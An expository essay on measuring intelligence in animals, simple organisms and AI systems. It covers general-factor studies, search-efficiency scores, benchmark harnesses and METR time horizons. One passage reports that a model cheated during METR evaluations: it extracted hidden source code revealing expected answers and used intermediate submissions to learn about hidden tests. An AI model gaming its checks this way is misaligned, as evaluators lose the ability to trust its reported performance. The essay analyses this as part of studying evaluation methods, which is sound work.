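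Unreliable tests could partly explain the weak correlation. An animal may be distracted or not hungry on the day of a test, and researchers have rarely checked whether it would score similarly on another day. If each test had a reliability of 0.4, a figure chosen only for illustration, Spearman's correction would raise the correlation from 0.18 to 0.18/0.4 = 0.45. A correction that large would need good evidence.

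Positive correlations could also come from something other than intelligence. For example, a hungry mouse may do better on every test with a food reward, and a bold one may find more solutions because it explores more. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* raises the possibility that a lifetime of exploring gives dogs more practice at solving problems. In 2007, Grossman and colleagues tested the link between exploration and learning in mice by using a drug to change how strongly the animals reacted to stress. The drug changed how much the mice explored without a matching change in their general learning ability, so boldness alone probably doesn't explain the general factor in mice. Most experiments like this couldn't be done on people, which is a good reason to study animals.

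In 2011, Reader, Hager and Laland searched about 4,000 papers for reports of innovation, tool use, social learning and extracting hidden food in 62 primate species. A single factor accounted for 47 per cent of the variation between species in these behaviours, as well as in diet and group size. Direct tests have given less support to a general factor. In *A Modular Mind?*, long-tailed macaques and olive baboons did the same tasks and differed in particular abilities in ways that a general factor couldn't explain. In another study, a single factor was not enough to explain the differences between individual chimpanzees.

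A factor that explains differences between species doesn't necessarily explain differences between individuals of the same species. Larger species of mammal tend to live longer than smaller ones, for example, but larger dogs tend to die younger than smaller dogs. So even if chimpanzees outperform lemurs on nearly everything, it doesn't follow that a chimpanzee that is good with tools will be good at learning from others.

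### Do larger brains help birds settle in new places?

Even if they found a general factor, researchers would need a measure of success outside the test battery to show that intelligence helps an animal succeed. People accidentally provided one by releasing birds all over the world, often for hunting or because settlers missed the birds they had grown up with. Some of these populations lasted and others died out.

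In 2005, the biologist Daniel Sol and his colleagues analysed 645 introductions of 195 species. The data supported their prediction that species with larger brains for their body size would establish themselves more often, because they could change their behaviour to suit unfamiliar conditions. Larger-brained species also tended to be more innovative, and the researchers found evidence that this was how larger brains helped them become established.

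The most obvious confounder is the number of birds released, since people may have released larger flocks of large-brained species. Suppose each released pair has an independent 5 per cent chance of founding a lasting population. Ten pairs would then have a 40 per cent chance of success (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and fifty pairs a 92 per cent chance. Sol and his colleagues therefore accounted for the effort put into each introduction. They also allowed for related species and nearby places, which aren't fully independent cases.

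Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, compared over 1,200 species and found that larger brains were more common among those in more variable environments. Variable environments may have favoured the evolution of larger brains, or birds that already had larger brains may have been better at moving in. The introduction study has an advantage over this kind of comparison because the birds' brain size predated their release, so settling in the new place can't explain it.

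People chose which birds to release and where, so the study isn't a randomised experiment. Brain size is only an indicator of intelligence, and species with larger brains may differ in other ways that help them survive.

Results for other animals are mixed. *Smart Moves* reports the same pattern in amphibians and reptiles in six of seven regions of the world, but in Australasia the species with smaller brains did better. One suggested reason is that food is scarce there and a large brain uses a lot of energy. Among fishes, Drake found in 2007 that success was associated with fecundity and parental care but not with brain size. Even among birds, brain size did not predict which of 40 crow and raven species could colonise islands, according to *How to behave when marooned*. A larger brain probably helps many land animals in new surroundings, but other factors also matter, and the disadvantages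 of a larger brain sometimes outweigh the benefits.

Some studies compare individuals within one species rather than brains across species. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* compares wild mice's test performance with their survival, much as studies of people compare test scores with later success. But health could affect both a mouse's performance and its survival, so these comparisons need controls too.

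### Large effects with simple causes

Impressive animal behaviour may have a simple cause. A beaver dam can be hundreds of metres long. It keeps the pond deep enough to cover the entrance to the beavers' lodge, and the beavers mend it when it leaks. One explanation is that a beaver understands that water is escaping and works out how to stop it. A simpler one is that it piles up sticks and mud wherever it hears running water. Both explanations predict the same behaviour at a real leak.

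The Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson tested whether beavers build to save their ponds or in response to the sound of running water by playing recordings of it through a loudspeaker. The beavers piled building material against the loudspeaker although nothing was leaking, which suggests that they were responding to the sound. This simple rule works well in a stream because the sound usually does come from escaping water. It doesn't fully explain dam-building, since beavers also block pipes that make little noise, but we could not have discovered the rule from the size of a dam.

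Automatic behaviour can also be learned. Burkart and colleagues point out that an animal can practise a skill until it becomes automatic, as a person does when learning to drive. To tell whether an automatic skill is learned or inborn, we would need to find out how the animal acquired it, for instance by raising some young animals without the chance to learn it.

Cyanobacteria have changed the environment far more than beavers have. These microbes live by photosynthesis and release oxygen as waste, and about 2.4 billion years ago that oxygen began to build up in the atmosphere. But the bacteria did not control the atmosphere in the sense of bringing about a chosen state. If volcanic gases had used up the oxygen, the bacteria would not have detected the shortage and made more. They do regulate conditions on a much smaller scale, such as the acidity inside their own cells.

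A useful test of control is to disturb the result of an organism's behaviour and see whether the organism restores it, preferably by different means. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, use William James's similar definition of intelligence as "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it". Flexibility alone isn't enough to show intelligence, though. *Food quality influences behavioural flexibility and cognition in wild house mice* notes that adjusting behaviour to new circumstances doesn't necessarily require demanding cognition.

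### Can one measure cover every living system?

Hochberg (2024), in *A Theory of Intelligences*, proposes a framework for everything from physical systems to people and AI. He divides intelligence into solving, which reduces uncertainty at one step of a task, and planning, which chooses a good sequence of steps. In a simplified version of his notation, his general equation is

intelligence = U × (α + β × A)

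U is the average share of the available information that the agent gains at each step, adjusted for how much it contributes to the goal. A compares the information along the agent's path with the information along the best possible path. The weights α and β add up to 1, and a larger β makes planning matter more.

Suppose two raccoons are opening a box with several latches. The first is good with latches but tackles them in a poor order, so U is 0.8 and A is 0.5. The second is clumsier but chooses the best order, so U is 0.6 and A is 1. If β is 0.2, the first raccoon scores 0.72 and the second 0.60. If β is 0.8, the first scores 0.48 and the second still scores 0.60. Hochberg acknowledges that any definition with several parts has to weight them arbitrarily, and in this example which raccoon counts as more intelligent depends on the choice of β.

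Observing only the outcome also makes it hard to judge the method. Hochberg asks how we should rank a poor method that happens to produce the right answer against a good method that produces a wrong one. A raccoon that paws at the box until it falls open has succeeded with a poor method. To give it a low score, we would have to know how it chose its movements, or test it on enough boxes for the method to fail.

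Hochberg's theory is also so broad that it counts even a physical process that creates order, such as minerals forming a crystal, as a bare minimum of intelligence. He says that physical systems have no goals and can't correct their errors, but most people would want both abilities before calling anything intelligent. It may be clearer to say that crystals have order, without calling that intelligence.

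Chis-Ciure and Levin use a single ratio instead. They compare how much an organism spends on reaching its goal with how much a blind search would spend:

K = log₁₀(cost of blind search / cost of the organism's search)

Search efficiency can be measured by the time or energy used. An organism that does no better than chance has a K of 0, and each extra point means its search is ten times more efficient.

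The first example is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that crawls towards a chemical signal. A cell moving at random would need roughly 15,000 to 20,000 seconds to cover 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length. The real cell is estimated to take 100 seconds, which is 150 to 200 times faster. K, the base-10 logarithm of that ratio, is therefore about 2.2 to 2.3.

The second example is flatworms in water containing barium chloride, which destroys their heads within about three days. By day 37, most of the worms have grown new heads that tolerate the chemical. About 2,700 gene transcripts differ in activity in the new heads. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that a worm had to find the right combination of ten genes out of the 2,700, from about 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds.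 The worm took 37 days, or 3.2 million seconds, which gives K ≈ 21.

Chis-Ciure and Levin defend the idea that a worm can have a goal with another experiment. Researchers changed the pattern of voltages in the bodies of one-headed flatworms. The worms looked the same as before, but when the researchers cut them, the pieces grew two heads. Chis-Ciure and Levin interpret the pattern as a stored representation of the body that the cells will build after an injury. This is good evidence that the worm has something like a set point. But a thermostat also has a set point, and turning it up in summer changes nothing until the weather gets cold, so having a set point is not by itself a sign of intelligence.

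Critics of this research doubt that simple organisms learn or decide in the usual sense. Chis-Ciure and Levin cite a 2021 review by Loy and colleagues, which found that experiments on associative learning in single-celled organisms had clear limitations and did not always replicate. An advantage of K is that researchers can measure how quickly an amoeba reaches its food without first settling those questions.

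### What the baseline does to the score

K depends on how we assume the blind searcher behaves. Chis-Ciure and Levin write that it "is only as good as the null model", meaning the random search used for comparison. For the amoeba, a different standard formula for random movement halves the blind searcher's time and lowers K by 0.3. K also depends on the real cell's time. A cell that covers 100 micrometres in 100 seconds is moving at 60 micrometres a minute. At 10 micrometres a minute, closer to the speeds biologists usually measure, the trip would take 600 seconds and K would be about 1.5. With either change, the amoeba still does much better than chance.

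The flatworm's score is much less certain, because nobody knows whether it needed to change exactly ten genes. Every other assumption in the table stays the same.

| Genes in the required combination | Possible combinations | K |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 million | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3.3 billion | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 8.6 |
| 10 | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 21.3 |

The worm does the same thing in every row. Its score also depends on how many combinations would work. If a million different ten-gene combinations could protect the head, a blind search would find one about a million times sooner, and K would fall from 21 to about 15. Chis-Ciure and Levin call their estimate very conservative, but that is true only if the task was to find one particular combination of at least ten genes.

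The task may not have required a search through every combination. Someone opening a lock with ten dials, each numbered 0 to 9, may need 10 billion tries if they get no feedback until every dial is right. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right number, 100 tries are enough, and K is about 8 for anyone who can hear the clicks. That is a real advantage, but using the clicks takes very little intelligence. Similarly, if each useful change in a gene's activity relieves a cell a little, the cell can keep that change and never has to search the combinations.

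A badly chosen baseline can also make an animal seem worse than chance. *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* uses a maze with 64 dead ends. One mouse made 76 visits to dead ends before it had seen half of them. A perfect explorer would need 32 visits, so the mouse's efficiency was 32/76, or 0.42. A computer that picked dead ends at random would need only about 44 visits on average, but it can jump across the maze, while the mouse has to walk. A fair random searcher would also have to walk, turning at random at each junction, and would waste many more visits by going back into nearby dead ends.

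Chis-Ciure and Levin therefore require the blind searcher to face the same constraints and costs as the organism. This rule is right, but it isn't always clear what counts as a constraint. An iron filing reaches a magnet much faster than it would by drifting at random. If the magnet's pull is a constraint on every possible path, the filing has a K of 0. If the pull is part of the filing's way of searching, K is high. Few people would find the filing a difficult case, but the line between the search and its constraints is much harder to draw in a cell, where chemistry both carries out the search and constrains it.

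When two organisms face the same problem, the baseline doesn't affect the difference between their K scores. If a normal amoeba reaches the food in 100 seconds and a mutant takes 1,000, their scores differ by exactly 1, however long a blind search would take. But comparisons across different problems depend heavily on the baseline. The flatworm's score of 21 and the amoeba's score of about 2 don't show that the worm is more intelligent, because most of the gap comes from how many possibilities Chis-Ciure and Levin assumed each had to search.

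## Do AI systems have a general factor of intelligence?

An animal that does well on one test does only slightly better than average on others. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are much more consistent. Researchers have measured this with Spearman's method, treating each model as a pupil and each benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) as a school subject. If the models that do best at law also tend to do best at arithmetic, scores on the two benchmarks correlate.

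A general factor describes differences within a group of models, whereas "artificial general intelligence" usually means ability at or above the human level. Three models that score 10, 20 and 30 per cent on every benchmark would have a perfect general factor, although all three are poor. A single model would have no general factor, even if it beat everyone at everything.

### Models as test-takers

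In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and their scores. Many were near-copies, so the researchers removed duplicates, partly by comparing names, leaving 591. They analysed the models' scores on twelve tests, which covered subjects such as mathematics, history, law, medicine and common sense. All the correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance in scores, compared with 40 to 50 per cent for people.

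The correlations are so high partly because models don't get tired or bored, so they can answer hundreds of questions per test, which makes their scores very reliable. Among the tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63. Several tests were also nearly the same. Three tests of knowledge and two of history correlated with one another at 0.94 or more. If we keep only one of these five, the average for the whole battery falls from 0.73 to about 0.65, which is still well above the human figure.

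Ilić and Gignac planned to fit a general factor with four narrower abilities beneath it, taken from a theory of human intelligence. That model produced negative variances, which are impossible, and a general factor on its own didn't fit well either. The figure of 66 per cent comes from a model they settled on after these failures, which has a general factor and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading. They called the general factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or mainly achievement.

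More recent models show a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, so if the factor explained all the correlations, any two benchmarks would correlate at 0.58 or more.

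### Is the general factor getting weaker?

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examines whether the general factor has changed as developers have found new ways to build models. It covers 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, but only 19 had scores on all five of its main benchmarks, which test general knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), short programs (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). Among those 19, the first principal component explained 90 per cent of the variance in scores.

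He then grouped the models into four periods and repeated the analysis within each, without the science benchmark. The last column of the table gives, to the nearest ten per cent, the share that four unrelated benchmarks would typically produce by chance with so few models.

| Period | Models | First component | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 70% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 50% |
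| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 50% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | 60% |

The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension was emerging that separates models that search deeply for an answer from models that recall a great deal. But the reported fall to 64 per cent is tentative, because it rests on four models and chance alone would give about 60 per cent. He acknowledges that he has too little data to test the second dimension statistically.

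The evidence for the earlier drop, from 92 to 80 per cent, is stronger. On all five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, the share fell from 92 to 77 per cent. Krakauer attributes this to laboratories specialising, and argues that general progress can't explain it because models within a six-month period are nearly the same age. However, the earlier period lasted thirteen months. He estimates that scores on competition mathematics were rising by about 34 points a year, so a year of shared progress could have inflated the 92 per cent. The average score also rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the two periods, which left less room for the later models' scores to differ.

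Krakauer also subtracts the first component from the scores and examines the correlations between the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that models trade one ability off against another. But the subtraction itself produces most of that average. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so each model's five remainders add up to roughly zero, and a model with a high remainder on one benchmark must have low ones on others. Five remainders with equal variances that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25, whether or not any abilities trade off.

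Competition mathematics and graduate science still correlate at +0.59 after the subtraction, and school arithmetic and programming at +0.53. This may mean that hard reasoning and routine execution are partly separate abilities, although the sample of 19 models is small.

### What could make the scores rise together?

A strong general factor in AI systems, as in people, could come from a single cause, from many overlapping processes, or from abilities that help one another develop. Models also have some possible common causes that schoolchildren don't.

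The most obvious confounder is release date, since developers build each new model to be better than the last at nearly everything. If release date correlated at 0.8 with each of two benchmarks, that alone would make the benchmarks correlate at 0.64. Krakauer removed this trend by calculating how far each model's score was above or below the score expected for its date. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all ten correlations stayed positive.

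*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports a similar analysis of 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks of a leaderboard in July 2026. The first factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variance that the benchmarks shared, and for 59.6 per cent after an adjustment for release date. The size of this drop is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of about 33 percentage points to a rise of about 5.

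Another candidate is a model's size, which is its number of parameters, the values set by training. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, size correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, with the steepest gains below about 10 billion parameters. Researchers can also test the effect of size by building the same kind of model in several sizes, which nobody can do with people. Ilić and Gignac cite an experiment with four versions of the model PaLM 2, which had between 3.9 and 16.1 billion parameters. Performance across 27 benchmarks rose with size, though more smoothly on some than on others.

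That experiment is good evidence that size is a common cause of the scores, but it doesn't show that size works through a single general ability. Extra parameters might instead improve thousands of separate processes at once, much as a larger budget lets Ines buy better machines, more spare parts and more training, even though these have no single quality in common.

Common ancestry can also make the evidence for a general factor look stronger than it is, because developers often make new models by adjusting existing ones. Suppose one base model beats another on every benchmark, and developers make a hundred variants of each. Most of the evidence for a general factor in a table of the 200 variants would repeat that one comparison. Removing near-copies reduces this problem, and the factor has remained when researchers have done so. Ilić and Gignac got very similar results from samples of 591,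 1,599 and 2,415 models. When Zhu counted each base model once, instead of counting every setting separately, the first factor's share rose to 90 per cent. But two models with different names and different base models may still come from the same laboratory and the same methods.

Most models also learn from much the same internet text. If some models learn more from it than others, this could explain which scores rise together. The text contains both medicine and law, so a model that absorbs more of it will improve at both, even if the two subjects draw on no common ability.

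Finally, developers know which benchmarks people will use to judge their models. A company that trains its model on practice material for all five of Krakauer's benchmarks will raise all five scores, just as a pupil with a tutor for every subject may do well in all of them. Some training data has even included the test questions. Krakauer also took most of his scores from reports by the developers, who may have published their most flattering results.

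Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models new tests adapted from three human psychological tests, including text puzzles generated by a program. The models' combined scores correlated at 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks, so coaching for those benchmarks probably doesn't fully explain the models' scores on them. With only ten models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97.

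### Separating size from capability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. If a "general ability" score mostly reflects how many parameters a model has, the test is unnecessary, because the model's description already gives that number. Kearns (2025) tried to separate size from capability in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using scores on 19 tasks from a public leaderboard.

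The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve to predict each task's scores from model size, and correlated how far the models' actual scores were above or below the predicted ones. This lowered the average correlation to 0.48. Models of the same size therefore differ in ways that affect many tasks at once.

| Study | What the researcher removed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
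| Kearns | Size | Average correlation 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Release date | First component 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor 74.5% | 59.6% |

None of these adjustments shows how much of the original pattern was false. If more parameters make a model more capable, removing the effect of size also removes some real differences in capability, just as adjusting for education can hide part of the effect of intelligence on income.

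Kearns therefore proposes a model, called structured capabilities, that doesn't simply subtract size:

capability = weight × log(size) + remainder

score = loading × capability + error

In the first line, capability can increase with model size, and the remainder allows for differences between models of equal size. The error in the second line covers problems with the test itself, such as a wrong answer in the marking key. The full statistical model has five capabilities and adjusts the scores because they can't go below 0 or above 100 per cent.

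An ordinary factor analysis of the same data gave one dominant factor with 72 per cent of the shared variance. The new model gave two large factors instead, with 41 and 36 per cent. Kearns presents this as a benefit of including size, but the adjusted scores gave almost the same split, 41 and 37 per cent, when size was left out. So the dominant factor seems to have split mainly because the scores were adjusted. Whether a set of models has one general factor or two can depend on how the researcher treats scores near the top and bottom of the scale.

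The new model also predicted scores on unseen tasks with an average error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and about 70 per cent of it came from a single task. The distinction between size and capability is sound, but these results don't yet show that the new model measures capability better.

### Does a theory of human abilities fit machines?

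Another approach starts from what psychologists know about human abilities. Krakauer writes that in 2025 Dan Hendrycks and others proposed a definition of artificial general intelligence based on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which many psychologists use to classify abilities. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, about sixteen broad abilities in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom. The broad abilities include reasoning about new problems, short-term memory, visual processing and knowledge. Under the proposal, an AI system would count as generally intelligent if it matched or exceeded the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

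A battery built on this theory could expose gaps that many similar benchmarks might not reveal. For example, none of Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests measured spatial ability. Such a battery doesn't require AI systems to have a general factor, but someone has to decide how to combine the scores. A model that scores 90 for knowledge and 10 for memory has the same average as one that scores 50 for both, although few employers would consider the two interchangeable.

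It is harder to show that each test measures the same ability in a machine as in a person. Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, argues that applying the theory of human intelligence to language models is a category error, because people forget things and can hold only a few items in mind at once, while a model can consult everything in its input text. The paper also states as a "theorem" that the general factor in language models is a function of correlations in the training data, limits of the architecture, sensitivity to the wording of prompts, and quirks in how models divide text into pieces, and that it has nothing in common with human *g*.

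That isn't a theorem, because Reddy doesn't specify the function, list any assumptions or offer a proof. To show that the two factors have nothing in common, Reddy would also need to establish what causes human *g*, which psychologists still dispute. Even the first item on the list may have a human counterpart, since schools teach many subjects to the same children.

The paper's experiment has a more basic fault. Every model scored 100 per cent on fifty knowledge questions when the researchers checked for exact matches with the expected answers, but only 25 to 62 per cent when another language model judged whether the answers contained the right idea. An answer that matches the correct one exactly must contain the right idea, so at least one of the scoring methods wasn't working. A scoring error is a much simpler explanation for the contradiction, which Reddy treats as evidence that the human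 theory doesn't apply to machines.

Better evidence for the objection comes from a test, adapted by Haznitrama and colleagues, that involves opening boxes to find hidden tokens without returning to boxes already ruled out. People found it hard mainly because they forgot which boxes they had opened. When the researchers showed them a list of their past moves, their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 out of 1. The models always had the list, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. Adding a text description, which contained no new information, raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99. The test seems to measure memory in people and something closer to the use of visual information in models.

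Eight of the ten models did poorly in different conditions from the ones people found hard, and sometimes the order of difficulty was nearly reversed. The models' scores on a picture version of Raven's Progressive Matrices correlated at only 0.09 with their average scores on ordinary benchmarks. These comparisons involve at most eleven people and a handful of models from 2025, so the exact figures may change. They are still a good reason to check what a human test measures in a machine before using the test's name for the result.

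*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports that 50 language models answered 45 questionnaires designed for people, and that one component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance between models. The questionnaires cover things like personality and values, so this component is not a general factor of ability. The paper also cites earlier work in which models' answers didn't show the structure expected from people.

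### Answering and acting

Most of the benchmarks in these studies test how well a model answers questions, not how well it controls an environment. When a model picks the right option in a question about contract law, its answer doesn't change anything in the world or affect the next question. A general factor across such tests could reflect a broad ability to answer questions without showing that the model can carry a plan through.

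Zhu's data come closer to measuring control, because they include four benchmarks based on paid professional work or tasks with several steps. In one, Terminal-Bench, a model has to complete jobs on a computer by typing commands, and the result of one command can affect what it should do next. A single operator ran every model in the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory, so the models had similar resources.

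The four benchmarks correlated almost as strongly with academic tests as with one another, and they didn't form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance. Predictions from the mean of the other eleven benchmarks explained 77 per cent of the variance across the four, and predictions from three factors explained 81 per cent. The three factors predicted better than the mean with linear methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

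So models that answer well also tend to be better at completing these tasks, which supports using one kind of score as evidence about the other. But the 77 per cent overstates how well answers alone predict action, because the eleven benchmarks always included the other three practical ones. Zhu didn't run the stricter test of predicting all four practical benchmarks from only the rest.

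## How can machines and humans be compared by what they control?

People and AI systems can both take interactive tests that measure how well an agent copes with unfamiliar surroundings. One such test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and then plan a way to reach the goal.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all of the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The report gives Astra, a model that OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, a score of 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

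The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model can write notes and carry them forward, but it has to decide what to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long histories so the model can keep using its earlier work. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which sets how much the model reasons before acting.

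| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Astra and the harness produced the 99.9 per cent together, and there is no single way to divide it between them. As the last column shows, the adapter added 36 points at one setting and more than 80 at another, so we can't subtract a fixed amount for the equipment.

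Mixing up the harnesses also distorts comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still a very large improvement.

Sol's low score was partly a result of the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the gain to settings that retain reasoning and condense long histories. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with the settings on. Strands Agents claims a score of 99.95 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 using its own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16 per cent.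 The claim needs independent confirmation because it comes from the harness's developer.

### Where does the agent end?

Whether we should count the adapter's memory as part of Astra depends on what we are comparing Astra with. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing different companies' models, because every model gets the same interface. The adapter may be fairer when we compare a model with a person, because a person playing a game usually remembers what she was thinking two moves ago. To put her in Astra's position under the Standard harness, we would have to wipe her memory between moves and leave her only her own notes.

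But the adapter doesn't make the conditions equal either. The people in ARC Prize's tests had no scratch pad, so they had to remember everything. Astra kept detailed notes in its own compact code, recording where objects were and which moves to make in what order.

The same problem arises when comparing two people. Suppose Ines and Tom take a test on factory breakdowns. Ines scores 90 with her notebook and 60 without it, while Tom scores 85 with his and 75 without it. To find out why Ines gains more, we could have them swap notebooks. If she still scores 90 with Tom's, she is probably good at using notes. If she drops to 70 and Tom does better with her notebook than with his own, her notebook was better. It would then matter whether she wrote it or inherited it from the last manager.

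Researchers can do the equivalent with AI systems by running several models in one harness and one model in several harnesses. They can also separate what they supply from what the model builds with it. In a further test, ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, and Astra wrote its own maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize sensibly treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the people it tested couldn't run code.

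Success rates also do not measure how much trial and error an agent needs. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about 52 per cent fewer per level on average. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished that level. Leaving out people who gave up probably makes the baseline harder to beat.

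However, the games pause between moves, so an agent can think for as long as it likes without using an action, which it couldn't do in a car or an operating theatre. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize points out that they don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

### What counts as success?

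People who agree about the equipment may still disagree about whether the agent succeeded. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compares models with people by the length of the tasks they can do, using a method described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success. A horizon of two hours therefore refers to tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model takes.

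GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated when METR (2026) evaluated it in June. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would check its work. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
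| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model did the same things in each case. To see how this happens, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solving three fairly, cheating on four and failing three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent (three out of six) if we leave out the four tasks where it cheated.

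Counting cheating as failure makes sense if we want to know whether the model can write the program. But finding the hidden tests also takes skill and gives the model control of its score. A single number can't describe both abilities. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model. It didn't regard any of the three estimates as robust, and it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks.

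*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented newer METR evaluations in November. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve quickly on work that a computer can check, such as programming, but did worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

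A time horizon may therefore depend heavily on which tasks researchers can grade. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks and so exaggerate what models can do at work. He reports that the length of task AI could handle inside OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. His criticism applies to using the chart to predict performance in an office, not to METR's results on its own tasks.

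### Does the same score mean the same thing?

Before comparing two groups, psychologists check for measurement invariance, which means that a test relates to ability in the same way in both. In symbols,

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

Once we know someone's ability, learning which group they belong to shouldn't change what score we expect. A simple model of a test is

score = starting level + slope × ability + remainder

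The starting level is the expected score of someone with an ability of zero, and the slope is the number of points each extra unit of ability adds. Comparing scores is fair only if both are the same for people and machines.

Suppose a person's score is 20 + 10 × ability, while a model's score is 50 + 5 × ability because the harness keeps a perfect record of past moves. If a person and a model both score 60, the person's ability is 4 and the model's is 2. A ten-point gap is one unit of ability between two people but two units between two models.

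Differences in bodies can break invariance, because a robot with a clumsy gripper may fail to open a latch even if it knows how the latch works. Similarly, a model may do badly on a puzzle because it has trouble reading the picture. This seems to have happened to GPT-5 on the box-opening test, where a text description raised its score.

Tools change what a task measures. Long multiplication tests arithmetic in someone working on paper, but hardly tests it in someone with a calculator. Training also changes what a task measures, because a model that has seen thousands of similar games may need only memory where a newcomer has to reason. A time limit may test how fast people think, but only how fast the computer runs when a program does the task. Motivation can differ as well, since ARC Prize paid people $5 for each game they completed, an incentive that doesn't apply to a model.

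Researchers can look for such problems by comparing results task by task. Suppose people and models both solve 60 per cent of a set of games, but people solve 80 per cent of the mazes and 40 per cent of the counting games, while models do the reverse. If the games measured a single ability in the same way in both groups, groups with the same total would also have matching scores on each kind of game. The differences here would show that the games don't measure a single ability in the same way in both groups.

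### Can we compare them at all?

Some people conclude that intelligence in different contexts can't be compared. An octopus opens shells and squeezes through gaps, an accountant finds errors in a budget, and neither would be any good at what the other does. Any test we choose will be based on some way of life, so it will favour those who share it.

No neutral test exists, but that doesn't make every comparison arbitrary. If one agent does at least as well as another on every task and better on some, it ranks higher however we weight the tasks. If each does better on different tasks, we can still say which ones, and we need weights only to pick an overall winner.

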